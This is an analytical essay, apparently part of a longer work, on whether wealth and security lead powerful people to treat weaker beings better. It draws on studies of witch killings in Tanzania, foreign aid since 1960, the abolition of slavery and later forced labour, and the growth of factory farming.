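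In *Poverty and Witch Killing*, Miguel (2005) studied violence within families in the Meatu district of Tanzania, where relatives sometimes kill elderly women whom they accuse of witchcraft. Miguel asked officials in 67 villages about murders and natural disasters over 11 years, and recorded 65 witch killings and 68 other murders. Droughts and floods cut incomes by about a quarter. Witch killings roughly doubled in years of extreme rainfall, an increase of about 0.085 per village. Other murders did not increase, so a general breakdown of order can't explain the change.

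Miguel thinks that loss of income mattered more than the search for a scapegoat, because epidemics, which people there also attribute to witches, neither reduced incomes nor affected the number of killings. His estimate of the increase in killings is not very precise. When he controlled for events that affected the whole district in a given year, the increase fell to 0.056 killings and was no longer statistically significant.

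Lewis was right that people who don't believe in witches have no reason to execute them. The extra killings in years of extreme rainfall were concentrated in villages where traditional religion was strong, and many other parts of Tanzania that are poor and prone to drought have far fewer such killings. But belief alone doesn't explain the extra killings, because the villagers believed in witches in good years too and killed fewer of them. Of those asked which crimes led to attacks on witches, 95 percent named causing a death and only 5 percent named causing drought. The villagers' beliefs gave them a justification for killing, while hardship seems to have affected how often they acted on it.

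Money may also protect the likely victims directly. Miguel notes that witch killings dropped sharply in South Africa's Northern Province after an old-age pension was introduced in the early 1990s. A grandmother with a pension brings money into the household, so her relatives would lose that income by killing her. But much else changed in South Africa at the time, so the drop could have had other causes.

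Both weather studies support a link between one part of capability, material security, and the safety of weaker people. When poor people suddenly become poorer or less secure, weak people near them are in more danger. The studies provide little evidence about what happens when comfortable people become more comfortable.

### Foreign aid since 1960

Foreign aid provides some evidence about how comfortable people treat weaker ones, since most recipients can't vote in the donor countries or threaten them. According to Our World in Data (2025), rich countries on the Development Assistance Committee, the main group of donors, have increased their aid from $39 billion a year in 1960 to $213 billion after adjusting for inflation, but their incomes grew faster. The table shows aid as a share of the donors' combined national income.

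| Year | Aid as a share of national income |
|---|---|
| 1960 | 0.49% |
| 2000 | 0.21% |
| 2023 | 0.37% |
| 2024 | 0.34% |
| 2025 | 0.26% |
| 2028 (projected) | 0.21% |

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which collects these figures, changed how it counts loans in 2018, but this added only 1.6 percent to the total for 2025, too little to explain the long decline. The United States gave 0.54 percent of its income in 1960 and 0.085 percent in 1997, according to IndexMundi's *United States*, although the average American had become more than twice as rich.

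In the earlier illustration, an agent with a fixed level of concern gives away a share of its wealth that rises and then levels off. But donor governments gave a falling share over the rest of the twentieth century. Either their concern for the foreign poor weakened, or much of the early aid had other purposes. The second explanation seems more likely, because the United States and the Soviet Union used aid to win allies during the Cold War. When that rivalry ended and the donors became safer, they cut aid for three years in a row, whereas we would expect them to give more if security made them generous.

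Hardship at home has not usually led donors to cut aid either. OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) shows that aid grew by 38 percent across the oil shocks of the 1970s and kept rising through the 2008 financial crisis, though it dipped a few years later. In 2020 aid grew by 4 percent even though the donors' economies shrank by about 4 percent.

In 2025 aid fell by 23.1 percent after inflation, the largest annual drop on record, while the donors' economies grew by 1.7 percent. The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) attributes three quarters of the fall to the United States, which cut its aid by 56.9 percent and dismantled its aid agency, USAID. Germany, France, Britain and Japan also cut aid. DW reports that the United States now gives a smaller share of its income than any other committee member.

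The OECD projects that aid will fall by a further 6.9 percent in 2026. If every donor kept giving the same share of its income as in 2025, aid would rise by 1.4 percent instead, so the donors are choosing to give less. The OECD's reasons include pressure on budgets, international tension and demands for more defence spending. Fear of war could explain part of the European cuts, but it does much less to explain why the United States, the richest and most heavily armed country, made by far the deepest cuts.

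Cavalcanti, de Oliveira Ferreira de Sales and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2025 that American aid cuts would cause about 14 million additional deaths by 2030 (uncertainty range 8.5 million to 19.7 million), including 4.5 million among children under five. They compared USAID keeping its 2023 funding with losing 83 percent of it, as UCLA explains. A later study in *The Lancet Global Health*, covering all donors, forecast 9.4 million deaths by 2030 on current trends and 22.6 million if the cuts became severe, according to CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030*. These forecasts depend on how much past aid reduced deaths and on whether other governments or charities replace the money. Even if the toll is much lower than the main estimates, it could still run into the millions.

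Aid is an imperfect measure of concern. In 2025, about 13 percent went on housing and supporting refugees inside the donor countries. Ukraine received $44.9 billion from the donors and EU institutions, more than all the least developed countries combined. Many Europeans sympathise with Ukrainians, but they also see Ukraine's defence as important to their own.

Fewer people live in extreme poverty than in 1960, so the poor need a smaller share of rich countries' income. That may justify part of the long decline in the share donors give, but it can't justify the recent cuts, which fell heavily on the people who needed help most. Direct aid from donor governments to sub-Saharan Africa fell by 26.3 percent in 2025, and the OECD expects it to fall another 11.6 percent in 2026. In Malawi, which gets about 60 percent of its health funding from abroad, the OECD projects that direct health aid will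 halve between 2024 and 2026. Donor countries give far more money than in 1960, so greater wealth may well have enabled them to help more people, but it has not led them to give up a larger share of what they have.

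## Slavery and whether wealth and knowledge ended it

Abolishing slavery is a harder test than foreign aid of whether capable societies come to care about the weak. Aid costs rich countries well under 1 percent of their income, while abolition meant giving up one of the most profitable businesses in the world. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and passed a law in 1833 to free the slaves in most of its colonies, while it was becoming the first industrial country. Optimists take this as evidence that wealth and knowledge make people kinder, but pessimists reply that Europeans had used their growing wealth and knowledge to enslave people for the previous three centuries.

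### How capability enlarged slavery

Greeks, Romans and Vikings kept slaves, as did many societies in Africa and Asia. From the sixteenth century, Europeans expanded slavery with ocean-going ships, credit, insurance and large plantations that grew sugar for export. West African rulers and merchants sold captives to European traders, who shipped them to the Americas and often sold them to planters on credit. SlaveVoyages' *Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade*, which is based on shipping records, estimates that about 12.5 million people were taken from Africa between 1501 and 1866 and that about 10.7 million survived the crossing. SlaveVoyages has records of about 36,000 voyages and estimates that there were roughly 5,000 more.

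Slave traders took about 13,000 people between 1501 and 1525, 353,000 between 1601 and 1625, and 1.1 million between 1701 and 1725. The trade peaked at 2 million people between 1776 and 1800, late in the Enlightenment. British ships carried more captives than any other country's between 1751 and 1800.

Technology also helped slavery spread in the United States. In 1793 Eli Whitney built the cotton gin, a machine that separated cotton fibre from its seeds much faster than people could by hand. The economist Evsey Domar (1969) notes in *The Causes of Slavery* that it greatly increased the profits of slavery. Planters took slaves west to grow cotton, and the country's enslaved population rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost 4 million in 1860, even though Congress had banned importing slaves from 1808.

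### Why scarce labour leads to force

Domar used a simple model to explain why landowners resort to force. If anyone can farm good land for free, workers won't accept less from an employer than they could produce on their own farms, and an employer who pays them that much makes no profit. People who want to live off others' farm work therefore have to stop the workers from leaving. Domar concluded that free land, free workers and landowners who don't work can't all exist together, though any two can. The Dutch scholar Herman Nieboer had tested a similar idea in 1900, so economists call it the Nieboer-Domar hypothesis.

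Russian peasants were free before 1550. Then the state conquered huge areas to the east and south-east, peasants moved there, and the landowners who served in the army ran short of workers. A century later, the law bound the peasants to their landlords as serfs. The American South also had plenty of fertile land and too few people willing to work it for someone else.

But scarce labour only gives landowners a motive. They also need a government that will help them, and Domar admitted he could not predict when they would get one. The American North had plenty of land and became a region of family farms. The Black Death made labour scarce in fourteenth-century England, but serfdom did not return, and Domar had no good economic explanation for this. The economic historians Klein and Ogilvie found more support for his theory in Bohemia, where economic conditions and politics both helped shape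 serfdom.

Domar also asked whether progress would lead owners to free their slaves. Suppose that a free worker produces *F* and earns a wage of *w*, while a slave produces *S* and costs *k* to keep alive. An owner gains by switching to free workers only if

*F* − *S* > *w* − *k*

The table shows what this means with invented numbers.

| Situation | *F* | *S* | *w* | *k* | Profit from a free worker | Profit from a slave |
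|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 70 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| Technology raises output and wages by half | 150 | 105 | 90 | 20 | 60 | 85 |
| A growing population pushes wages down | 100 | 70 | 25 | 20 | 75 | 50 |

Technology widens the gap in output between free workers and slaves, but in this case it raises wages by even more, so slavery becomes more attractive. Other kinds of technical progress could have the opposite effect. When wages fall close to subsistence, owners stop using slaves because free people are then so poor that they cost little to hire, and owners need not care about anyone in either case.

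### Smith's pessimism

Adam Smith thought slavery was deeply unjust and also bad business, because free tenants keep part of what they grow and so farm better. But in 1763 he told his students at Glasgow that slavery would probably never disappear. In the notes that survive as his *Lectures on Jurisprudence*, he also argued that slaves suffer most in rich and free societies.

Rich owners, Smith said, can afford so many slaves that they live in constant fear of revolt and rely on terror to keep control. Planters in the Caribbean sugar islands hung troublesome slaves in iron collars and left them to starve. He thought wealth also reduces sympathy, because a poor farmer works and eats beside his slave, while a nobleman's life is so different that he "will hardly look on him as being of the same kind". Political freedom makes matters worse because the owners write the laws in a republic, whereas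 an absolute king loses nothing by restraining the owners. Smith concluded that where slavery was widespread, a humane person should hope that wealth and freedom never arrived.

Smith thought that owners resisted change because they loved domination. Scottish coal miners were still bound to their pits, and he estimated that they earned about four times what free miners would have cost. He thought the owners kept the system anyway because they enjoyed giving orders and hated bargaining with people they considered inferior. Garrett (2025), in *Gewgaws, Baubles, Frivolous Objects, and Trinkets*, points out that Smith thought commercial society had made husbands and fathers gentler, so it is puzzling that it made masters crueller. Part of the answer may be that other relatives could restrain a husband or father, but nobody in the household could restrain a master.

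Smith's picture of kindly planters in North America was much too flattering. Still, the enslaved population there grew through births, while deaths outnumbered births in the richer sugar islands. His argument is a problem for the view that wealth makes people secure and security makes them kind, because people who get rich by holding others captive have good reason to fear their captives.

Smith was wrong that slavery would last, but he was partly right about who would defend it. Slaveholders who made their own laws, as in the American South, did not vote to end slavery. Britain's Parliament sat thousands of miles from the plantations, and most of the people who petitioned it owned no slaves.

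### Whether slavery had stopped paying

Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that economic change ended British slavery. According to the New York Review of Books, he asked whether slavery helped pay for industrialisation, and whether moral conviction overcame material interest when Britain turned against slavery. On the second question, Williams argued that the sugar colonies were in decline after American independence and that British manufacturers no longer wanted to protect them from foreign competition.

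The historian Seymour Drescher challenged the claim of decline in *Econocide* (1977), whose title suggests that Britain destroyed a healthy part of its economy. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, by the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape, draws on his figures and others. British ships carried 52 percent of the captives who crossed the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805–06. Both shares were rising. In the 35 years after Britain abolished its slave trade, sugar production fell by nearly 25 percent in the British West Indies and rose by more than 210 percent in competing slave economies.

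Most historians now reject the idea that British slavery was already in economic decline at the time of abolition. In *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, the historian Wyman-McCarthy (2023) writes that Williams's point about the rise of free-market ideas has held up better. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that slavery had become less profitable in some places, such as Barbados, but that he knew of no slaveholders in the Americas who had given it up because it was no longer profitable.

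Industrial growth may also have helped end slavery by giving more influence to people who had little to lose from abolition. For *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (2023), Figueroa and Fouka collected about 12,000 petitions that British towns sent to Parliament against slavery and the slave trade between 1788 and 1833. They compared parishes over time, using coal deposits and the sites of fifteenth-century water mills to predict where industry would grow. Industrialising parishes sent more petitions. Manufacturers were also the largest group among the identified signatories of an 1806 petition from Manchester, and they tended to sign early.

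In Parliament, 30 percent of MPs with merchant interests had links to slave ownership, compared with 15 percent of the gentry, 7 percent of titled nobles and just one manufacturer. Industrialist MPs were more likely to vote against the slaveholders' interests in 1833. They also talked more about harm and fairness in debates on other subjects, and Figueroa and Fouka found no sign that support for free trade explained their votes. So wealth probably helped to end British slavery, but mainly by giving power to people who already disliked it and did not profit from it. Growth that enriches slaveholders, as cotton did in the American South, helps to keep slavery going.

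### Why people began to feel responsible

Most Britons who thought about slavery in the mid-eighteenth century already considered it wrong but did nothing about it. In two articles published in 1985, the historian Thomas Haskell argued that markets changed people's sense of what they were responsible for. He pointed out that we don't usually blame ourselves for suffering we see no practical way to prevent. Long-distance trade taught merchants to keep promises to strangers, plan years ahead and consider the remote effects of their actions. He thought that once they were used to getting results on the other side of an ocean, they found it harder to regard slavery there as a misfortune they could do nothing about.

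This would help explain why Quaker businessmen were so prominent in the movement. Other historians pointed out to Haskell that the Netherlands is a counterexample. It was one of the most commercial societies in Europe, but it never had a mass movement against slavery and kept slaves in its colonies until 1863. Markets may have made people more able to act against distant cruelty without making them want to. The same skills also allowed merchants to run the slave trade.

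Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) puts more emphasis on the American Revolution. During the conflict, Americans blamed British merchants for the slave trade, and the British mocked American slaveholders who demanded liberty. Slavery became a political issue, and after Britain lost the war, opposing it became a way to show that the country was still virtuous. In the interview *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown says the war made the antislavery movement possible but did not cause it.

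A small group of campaigners then took advantage of the moment. Quakers had first banned slaveholding among themselves, partly to protect their distinct identity, and later campaigned against it publicly. Thomas Clarkson was in his twenties when he helped found the London abolition committee in 1787, and Brown thinks he wanted to make a name for himself as well as to help the enslaved. Brown believes nearly all the abolitionists had some other purpose that mattered to them at least as much. He thinks they were still sincere, but few asked enslaved people what they wanted, and most believed in white superiority.

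Brown's account fits the evidence that knowledge alone wasn't enough, since people knew about the cruelty for decades before they acted. But he now gives more weight than he did in the book to Enlightenment criticism of the legal arguments for slavery and to the new value people placed on strong feeling.

### Resistance by the enslaved

Slaves were much weaker than their owners, but those in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, freed themselves by force. They numbered about half a million when they rose up in 1791. The French government abolished slavery throughout its empire in 1794, largely because the rebels had already ended it in Saint-Domingue. Napoleon tried to restore it in 1802, but the former slaves defeated his army and founded Haiti in 1804. France later demanded 150 million francs from the new country as compensation for the former owners.

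The revolt showed slaveholders elsewhere what could happen to them, but it also let them associate abolition with bloodshed. In Jamaica, tens of thousands of slaves joined a rebellion at Christmas in 1831. The authorities executed more than 300 people, and the rising helped to persuade British MPs that they might lose the colonies if they kept slavery. Freeing almost 4 million people in the United States took a civil war, in which about 180,000 Black soldiers fought for the Union.

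This part of the history supports the view that concern follows bargaining power. It also makes abolition weaker evidence about how the strong treat beings that can't resist at all. Slaves could fight, run away, give evidence of their suffering and publish books about it, as the former slaves Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano did in London. Fear can't fully explain abolition, though, because British campaigners had won wide public support before the revolt of 1791.

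### What abolition cost Britain

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that opposing slavery cost Britain about 1.8 percent of its national income each year from 1808 to 1867, several times the share that rich countries now give in foreign aid. They also estimate that Britain lost about 5,000 lives in the effort, most of them to disease.

Most of the 1.8 percent was business Britain gave up. The slave trade accounted for 0.55 percent, and lost exports to the West Indies for 0.54 percent. The navy, diplomacy and courts cost only 0.05 percent. The items Kaufmann and Pape list add up to 1.95 percent, so the total is approximate. Any such estimate also depends on how much British trade would have grown if slavery had continued.

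The government paid slave owners £20 million under the 1833 law, about 40 percent of its annual spending, and did not finish repaying the money it had borrowed until 2015. The former slaves got nothing, and most had to keep working for their old masters as unpaid "apprentices" until 1838. Parliament wanted to end slavery without challenging the principle that the state should not take property from the rich.

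Some supporters of abolition knew they would lose money. In 1789, 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the slave trade even though they expected to sell fewer goods to Africa. The naval patrols off West Africa were controversial because they were expensive. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports a study by Gwee and Tan, who found that ideology best explained how MPs voted on whether to end the patrols.

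But people can make sacrifices for moral reasons without being moved mainly by concern for the victims. Kaufmann and Pape argue that the strongest supporters of abolition were Protestants outside the Church of England who feared that God would punish the nation for slavery and saw it as part of a wider corruption at home. They succeeded because the main parties sometimes needed their votes. Brown told 80,000 Hours that signing a petition required no sacrifice from most Britons. The costs of abolition were spread thinly, and when people noticed them, their commitment was limited. Protecting sugar grown by free workers cost British consumers more than £5 million a year from 1835, and in 1846 Parliament voted to let in slave-grown sugar on equal terms.

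### Whether slavery would have ended anyway

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill argues that abolition might easily not have happened. Because abolition spread from Britain in a single wave, nobody can check whether other societies would have reached it independently. MacAskill asks whether it was more like the use of electricity, which was probably bound to spread once people had the idea, or the wearing of neckties, a custom that might never have caught on.

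He finds little sign of a steady trend towards freedom before the eighteenth century. Western Europe gave up serfdom at home and then enslaved millions of Africans abroad. Serfdom grew harsher in parts of eastern Europe after the Black Death. Chinese rulers restricted slavery several times, but it returned under later dynasties. Even after the British campaign began, success was uncertain. In 1824 the abolitionist leader Thomas Fowell Buxton would reportedly have settled for ending slavery within 70 years. Ethiopia abolished slavery only in 1942, Saudi Arabia in 1962 and Mauritania in 1980.

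MacAskill also considers the historian David Eltis's view that the spread of liberal ideas made abolition very likely, because people who believed in equal rights could not consistently defend slavery. He replies that societies can tolerate such inconsistencies for a very long time. The strongest evidence for Eltis's view would be several abolitionist movements that arose independently. France had its own critics of slavery, but the founder of its main abolitionist society got the idea while visiting London.

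One reason to think industrial growth would have ended slavery anyway is that the first mass movement against slavery arose in the first industrial country. Machines can replace forced labour, and it is hard to make people do skilled or creative work by whipping them. Economic growth also creates a large middle class with little stake in slavery. Brown, a guest on 80,000 Hours, considered this the most promising version of the argument but did not accept it.

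The claim about machines is weaker than it looks. Mechanical cotton harvesting became widespread in the American South only after the Second World War. Slaves in ancient Greece worked as bankers, craftsmen and managers. Owners everywhere have also used slaves as servants and for sex, and factory machines would not have prevented that. Domar's calculation also shows that progress can make slavery more profitable. Brown thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century.

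Brown goes too far, though, in saying that no country abolished slavery without Britain's example or pressure. Haiti abolished it by revolution, and Pennsylvania began gradual abolition in 1780, seven years before the London committee first met. These cases were not fully independent, since Quakers were active in both Pennsylvania and London, and Haiti's rebels drew on French revolutionary ideas. But they suggest that abolition could happen in more than one way. Brown thinks that a movement was unlikely to start, but that once campaigners had made slavery a permanent political issue, some kind of legal attack on it became much more likely.

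Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* objects that MacAskill's story gives too little space to revolts, war and buying off slave owners. This is a fair criticism of his account of how slavery ended, but it does less to weaken his main conclusion that abolition might not have happened, because wars and revolts can also turn out differently. The evidence doesn't support a confident estimate of how likely abolition was, but it gives little support to the claim that wealth and education would reliably have brought it about.

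### Forced labour after abolition

Abolition also failed to secure much of what campaigners had hoped for. During Reconstruction, after the American Civil War, Black men in the South gained the vote and won public office. The federal government stopped protecting them with troops in 1877, and white Southerners gradually took these rights away through violence and new laws. The number of registered Black voters in Louisiana fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904.

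The 1865 constitutional amendment that banned slavery made an exception for punishment, and Southern states used this exception to force prisoners, most of them Black, to work. Mississippi opened a prison plantation, Parchman Farm, in the early twentieth century. According to MacAskill, it made a profit worth $26 million in today's money over 1912 and 1913 and kept its worst practices until the 1970s. The United States was far richer by then than it had been in 1865.

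European governments used the fight against slavery to justify colonising Africa, then forced Africans to work. King Leopold's Congo was the most notorious case. French officials also conscripted labourers to build a railway from Brazzaville to the Atlantic between 1921 and 1934, and at least 17,000 of them died. France ended forced labour in its colonies in 1946, and Portugal in the early 1960s.

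Two of Europe's most powerful states also brought back forced labour at home. Nazi Germany used about 11 million forced labourers during the Second World War, and at the peak they made up about a quarter of its workforce. MacAskill puts the Soviet peak at 6 million forced labourers in 1946, or 8 percent of the country's workers. That figure must include people outside the main prison camps and colonies, which held about 2.5 million at their height. Both states used railways, records and police to control forced labour on a scale that few earlier governments could have managed.

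No country's law now permits slavery, which Brown calls real progress, but the practice continues illegally. In 2022 the International Labour Organization, the International Organization for Migration and the human rights group Walk Free estimated that 49.6 million people, about one in every 160 worldwide, were living in modern slavery on any given day in 2021. Of these, 27.6 million were in forced labour and 22 million were in forced marriages. The previous estimate, for 2016, was 40.3 million.

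Researchers dispute these numbers. Most of the estimate comes from household surveys in some countries, which the organisations extrapolated to countries without surveys. Surveys can easily miss people whose employers hide them, and victims may be afraid to answer honestly. Critics also object to adding forced marriage to forced labour, since the two may have different causes and many people in forced marriages are not slaves in the older legal sense. Part of the increase since 2016 may reflect better data. The definition of slavery is also broader now and the world's population is about eight times what it was in 1800, so it is misleading to say, as campaigners often do, that there are more slaves today than ever before.

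## What rising wealth has done to the treatment of animals

Unlike slaves, animals can't organise a revolt or describe what people do to them, so their treatment shows more clearly how the strong behave towards beings that can't fight back. Over the past two centuries, people in richer countries came to disapprove of cruelty to animals and passed many laws against it, while farmers began to kill far more animals and keep most of them in intensive systems.

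### What people say about farming

In a survey of about 1,000 British adults, between 74 and 96 percent called each listed farming practice unacceptable, according to Our World in Data's *Most people care about farm animals* (2026). The practices included gassing newborn chicks and cutting off piglets' tails. The most unpopular was keeping pigs for weeks in cages where they can't turn around. In a 2025 survey, 56 percent of British and 45 percent of American respondents supported banning factory farming. Yet about 90 percent of British adults eat meat or fish, so most people who object to these practices also pay for them.

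Richer people don't seem to disapprove of standard farming practices much more than poorer people do. Faunalytics, a charity that does research for animal advocates, asked Americans to rate these practices for *Public Acceptability Of Standard U.S. Animal Agriculture Practices*, and the average rating in every income group fell between "somewhat unacceptable" and "very unacceptable". Concern for animals also exists outside rich countries. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy cites a 2018 survey in which between 62 and 79 percent of people in the United States, Brazil, India and Russia agreed that animals used for food feel pain about as much as humans do.

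Respondents give up nothing by giving these answers, and advocacy groups often choose which practices to ask about. Many respondents also know little about farming. In a June 2026 poll of 2,050 British adults, 55 percent had never heard of farrowing crates, the narrow metal frames that hold a sow while she gives birth and nurses her piglets. After reading a description, more of them wanted to ban the crates than to allow them, according to the Conservative Animal Welfare Foundation's *CAWF National Polling Report 2026* (2026).

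### Animal protection law

In 1822 the British Parliament passed Martin's Act, one of the first national laws against cruelty to animals. It let magistrates fine people who mistreated horses, cattle or sheep. Parliament extended the law to dogs and banned bull-baiting and cockfighting in 1835, and began to regulate animal experiments in 1876. These laws mainly punished cruelty that served no accepted purpose, so they did not restrict ordinary farming.

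Some newer laws recognise that animals have feelings. Since 2009 the European Union's treaties have called animals "sentient beings" and required governments to pay full regard to their welfare, with exceptions for religious rites and cultural traditions. Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act of 2022 created a committee to examine how government policy affects animals. The Act covers octopuses, crabs and lobsters as well as vertebrates. Neither measure bans any farming practice.

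Bans on particular practices have come more slowly. The EU outlawed bare battery cages for hens in 2012 but still allows "enriched" cages, which have a perch, a nesting area and slightly more space. After 1.4 million citizens signed a petition against cages, the European Commission promised that by 2023 it would propose a ban for all farmed species, but it missed the deadline. Around 300 million animals in the EU still live in cages, according to Compassion in World Farming's *It's time to end cages*.

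On 25 November 2026, the EU's highest court ruled that the European Commission had failed in its obligations by not updating its timetable for cage-free reform (European Institute for Animal Law & Policy, *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform*, 2026). The ruling does not ban cages, but the Commission plans to ban them for laying hens (Harvey, *EU pushes ahead with plan to ban caged hen egg farming*, 2026). A leaked draft would give egg producers until 2040 to stop using cages (FarmingUK, *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages*, 2026), 28 years after the end of battery cages.

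British farmers keep about 23 percent of their hens in enriched cages and about 60 percent of their sows in crates for weeks at a time, according to Our World in Data. In December 2025 the government set out plans to move England away from both, but they are still legal.

In the United States, no federal law regulates how farmers treat animals on the farm. Animal cruelty is a felony in every state, but Open Philanthropy notes that these laws typically exempt farm animals. Some states have gone further. California bans the sale of eggs from caged hens, and in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld the state's similar rules for pork. The federal government sued California over its egg rules in 2025. Nevada suspended its own cage-free law for 120 days in February 2025, after bird flu had pushed up egg prices.

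Richer countries tend to have stricter animal protection laws, but wealth may not be the reason. *Determinants of Animal Protection Policy*, by Holst and Martens, covers 48 countries whose laws the charity World Animal Protection had graded from A to G. Income did not predict a country's grade once the study controlled for how democratic the country was and how many animal protection groups it had. Doubling the number of groups was associated with 91 percent higher odds of a better grade, which fits the idea that excluded beings need somebody to speak up for them. But people in richer countries have more time and money to run such groups, so wealth may still help indirectly. Holst and Martens also warn that with so few countries they could easily have missed a real effect of income.

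### How many animals people kill

Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses United Nations data, puts the number of land animals killed for food in 2024 at 87.9 billion, or about 11 for every human. The number rose by 1.85 percent that year, while the human population grew by 0.87 percent. Most were chickens. Ducks came second at 4.2 billion, more than pigs, sheep and cows combined.

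Governments record fish by weight, so researchers have to estimate how many die. Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare* gives two estimates for farmed fish killed in 2019, 77 billion and 124 billion. *If Humans Were Killed at the Same Rate as Animals for Food*, a blog post by Vegan Horizon, gives a range of 86 to 180 billion for 2022 and cites an estimate of 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild fish caught each year. Nobody keeps an official count of farmed insects, and scientists disagree about whether insects can suffer. In 2020 the research group Rethink Priorities estimated that farms raised between 1 and 1.2 trillion insects a year.

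| Animals | Estimated number per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Land animals | 87.9 billion | 2024 |
| Farmed fish | 86–180 billion | 2022 |
| Wild-caught fish | 1.1–2.2 trillion | recent decades |
| Farmed insects | 1–1.2 trillion | about 2020 |

The Sentience Institute estimates that about 74 percent of farmed land animals are on factory farms at any given time, or 94 percent of all farmed animals if fish are included, according to the food news site Green Queen. The share for land animals is about 85 percent in Britain and 99 percent in the United States.

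People generally eat more meat as they grow richer. Between 1961 and 2021, the supply of meat per person rose about twentyfold in South Korea and almost as much in China. Sentient Media's *How many animals are killed for food every day?* reports that the average person ate 2.86 kilograms of chicken in 1961 and 16.96 kilograms in 2022. Open Philanthropy points out that because of factory farming, the price of animal products rose much more slowly than wages, so better technology, as well as higher incomes, increased the harm to animals.

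Wealth alone does not determine how much meat a country eats, though. Americans eat roughly twice as much per person as the Japanese, and Indians eat less than people in many poorer countries. Comparing countries in 2003, the sociologists York and Gossard found that an extra $1,000 of income per person was associated with 2.67 more kilograms of meat a year in Western countries and 1.66 more in Africa, but had no significant link to meat consumption in Asia.

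### The animal welfare Kuznets curve

In 1955 the economist Simon Kuznets suggested that inequality rises as a poor country develops and falls once it becomes rich. Frank (2008), in *Is there an "animal welfare Kuznets curve"?*, asked whether harm to animals follows the same path. Harm might fall as societies become rich because they can invest in alternatives to meat, and because people may act on concern for animals only after meeting their own needs. If so, the growth of factory farming could be temporary.

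Researchers usually test for such a curve by fitting an equation of the form

harm = *bY* − *cY*²

where *Y* is income per person and other influences are left out for simplicity. If *b* and *c* are both positive, harm peaks when *Y* = *b*/(2*c*). Two studies that measured harm by the weight of meat people ate found peaks at incomes between about $40,000 and $61,000, in 2011 prices.

The weight of meat is a poor measure of harm to animals, because a kilogram of chicken takes many more animals than a kilogram of beef. A bachelor's thesis, *A Beef with Growth?* (Olsson and Alexandrie, 2019), instead estimates how many years of farm animals' lives go into feeding one person for a year. It uses data from 155 countries between 1992 and 2013 and counts land animals raised for meat, milk and eggs. Depending on the model, harm peaked at an income between $66,539 and $115,544. In 2013, about 98 percent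 of the countries had incomes below even the lowest of these estimates.

Farm-animal use per person may never peak as incomes rise, since a curve that keeps rising, but more and more slowly, fitted the data better than one that turns down. On the better-fitting curve, doubling a country's income adds between 78 and 150 days of farm-animal life per person each year, mostly from chickens. (The thesis gives 112 to 216 days for a 1 percent rise in income, but this is a hundred times what its coefficients imply.) The study left out fish, whose numbers have grown quickly.

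The best evidence for a downturn in harm to animals concerns pets. According to Faunalytics' *Improved Animal Welfare Is Related To Income Equality*, animal experiments overall increased with income among rich European countries, but experiments on cats and dogs may have begun to level off in the richest. People may have become gentler towards pets but not towards the animals they eat.

Living conditions can improve even while the number of animals rises, most clearly for hens. *Cage-free egg production and real gross domestic product*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares 53 countries. The cage-free share of eggs falls as income rises among the six poorest countries, shows no clear trend among the 13 middle-income countries, and rises with income among the 34 richest. This is probably because growing egg companies replace farmyard flocks with cages, and campaigners and lawmakers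 later get the cages removed.

In Britain, free-range eggs have risen from 10 to 75 percent of production, according to Our World in Data's *Three-quarters of eggs produced in the United Kingdom are free-range*. Studies suggest that moving hens from enriched cages to cage-free systems cuts the time they spend in pain by more than half. Chickens raised for meat have fared worse. By 2005, a typical 56-day-old bird weighed more than four times as much as one in the 1950s, and this rapid growth causes health problems.

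The total harm depends on the number of animals and how much each one suffers. If the number of land animals killed keeps growing at 1.85 percent a year, it will double in about 38 years. The average animal's suffering would have to halve in that time to keep the total the same. Some researchers multiply the number of animals killed by a score for how weak a country's laws are. That measure can fall as countries grow rich even if animals' lives do not improve, because richer countries tend to have stricter laws on paper.

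### An example: from beef to chicken

A cow yields about 360 kilograms of meat and a chicken about 1.7, according to Our World in Data's *What are the trade-offs between animal welfare and the environmental impact* (2024). Replacing the meat from one cow takes about 212 chickens. Meat chickens live for about six weeks, so their lives add up to about 24 years. If the cow would have lived for two years, replacing it with chickens means animals spend about 12 times as much time on farms.

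The average person in the EU eats about 80 kilograms of meat a year. That much beef would take less than one sixth of a cow, while that much chicken would take about 40 birds. Someone who ate only beef and switched to half as much chicken would go from less than a sixth of a cow a year to about 20 chickens, but a study that measured harm by weight would record a 50 percent improvement.

The chickens also tend to have worse lives, because farmers raise nearly all of them intensively while many cattle spend time outdoors. A cow's suffering might matter more than a chicken's because a cow has a more complex mind. But even if their conditions were equally bad, a year of a cow's suffering would have to count at least 12 times as much as a year of a chicken's for the switch to be harmless.

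People often switch from beef to chicken for good reasons. Chicken causes about 80 percent less greenhouse gas than beef, so a shopper who switches to protect future people from climate change may cause more animals to suffer. In Britain, a gradual shift from red meat to poultry has helped raise the number of animals killed by about 20 percent in a decade.

### Voting against cages but buying the eggs

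In 2008, 63 percent of California's voters supported Proposition 2, which banned small cages for hens. At the time, 90 to 95 percent of the eggs Californians bought came from hens in such cages, according to Lusk's *Why don't people vote like they shop?*. Bovay and Sumner (2013) cite an estimate that cage-free eggs cost about $1, or 56 percent, more per dozen. The average Californian eats about 300 eggs a year, according to NC State (2023), so switching would have cost roughly $25 a year. Most people who voted for the ban had apparently not chosen to pay that on their own.

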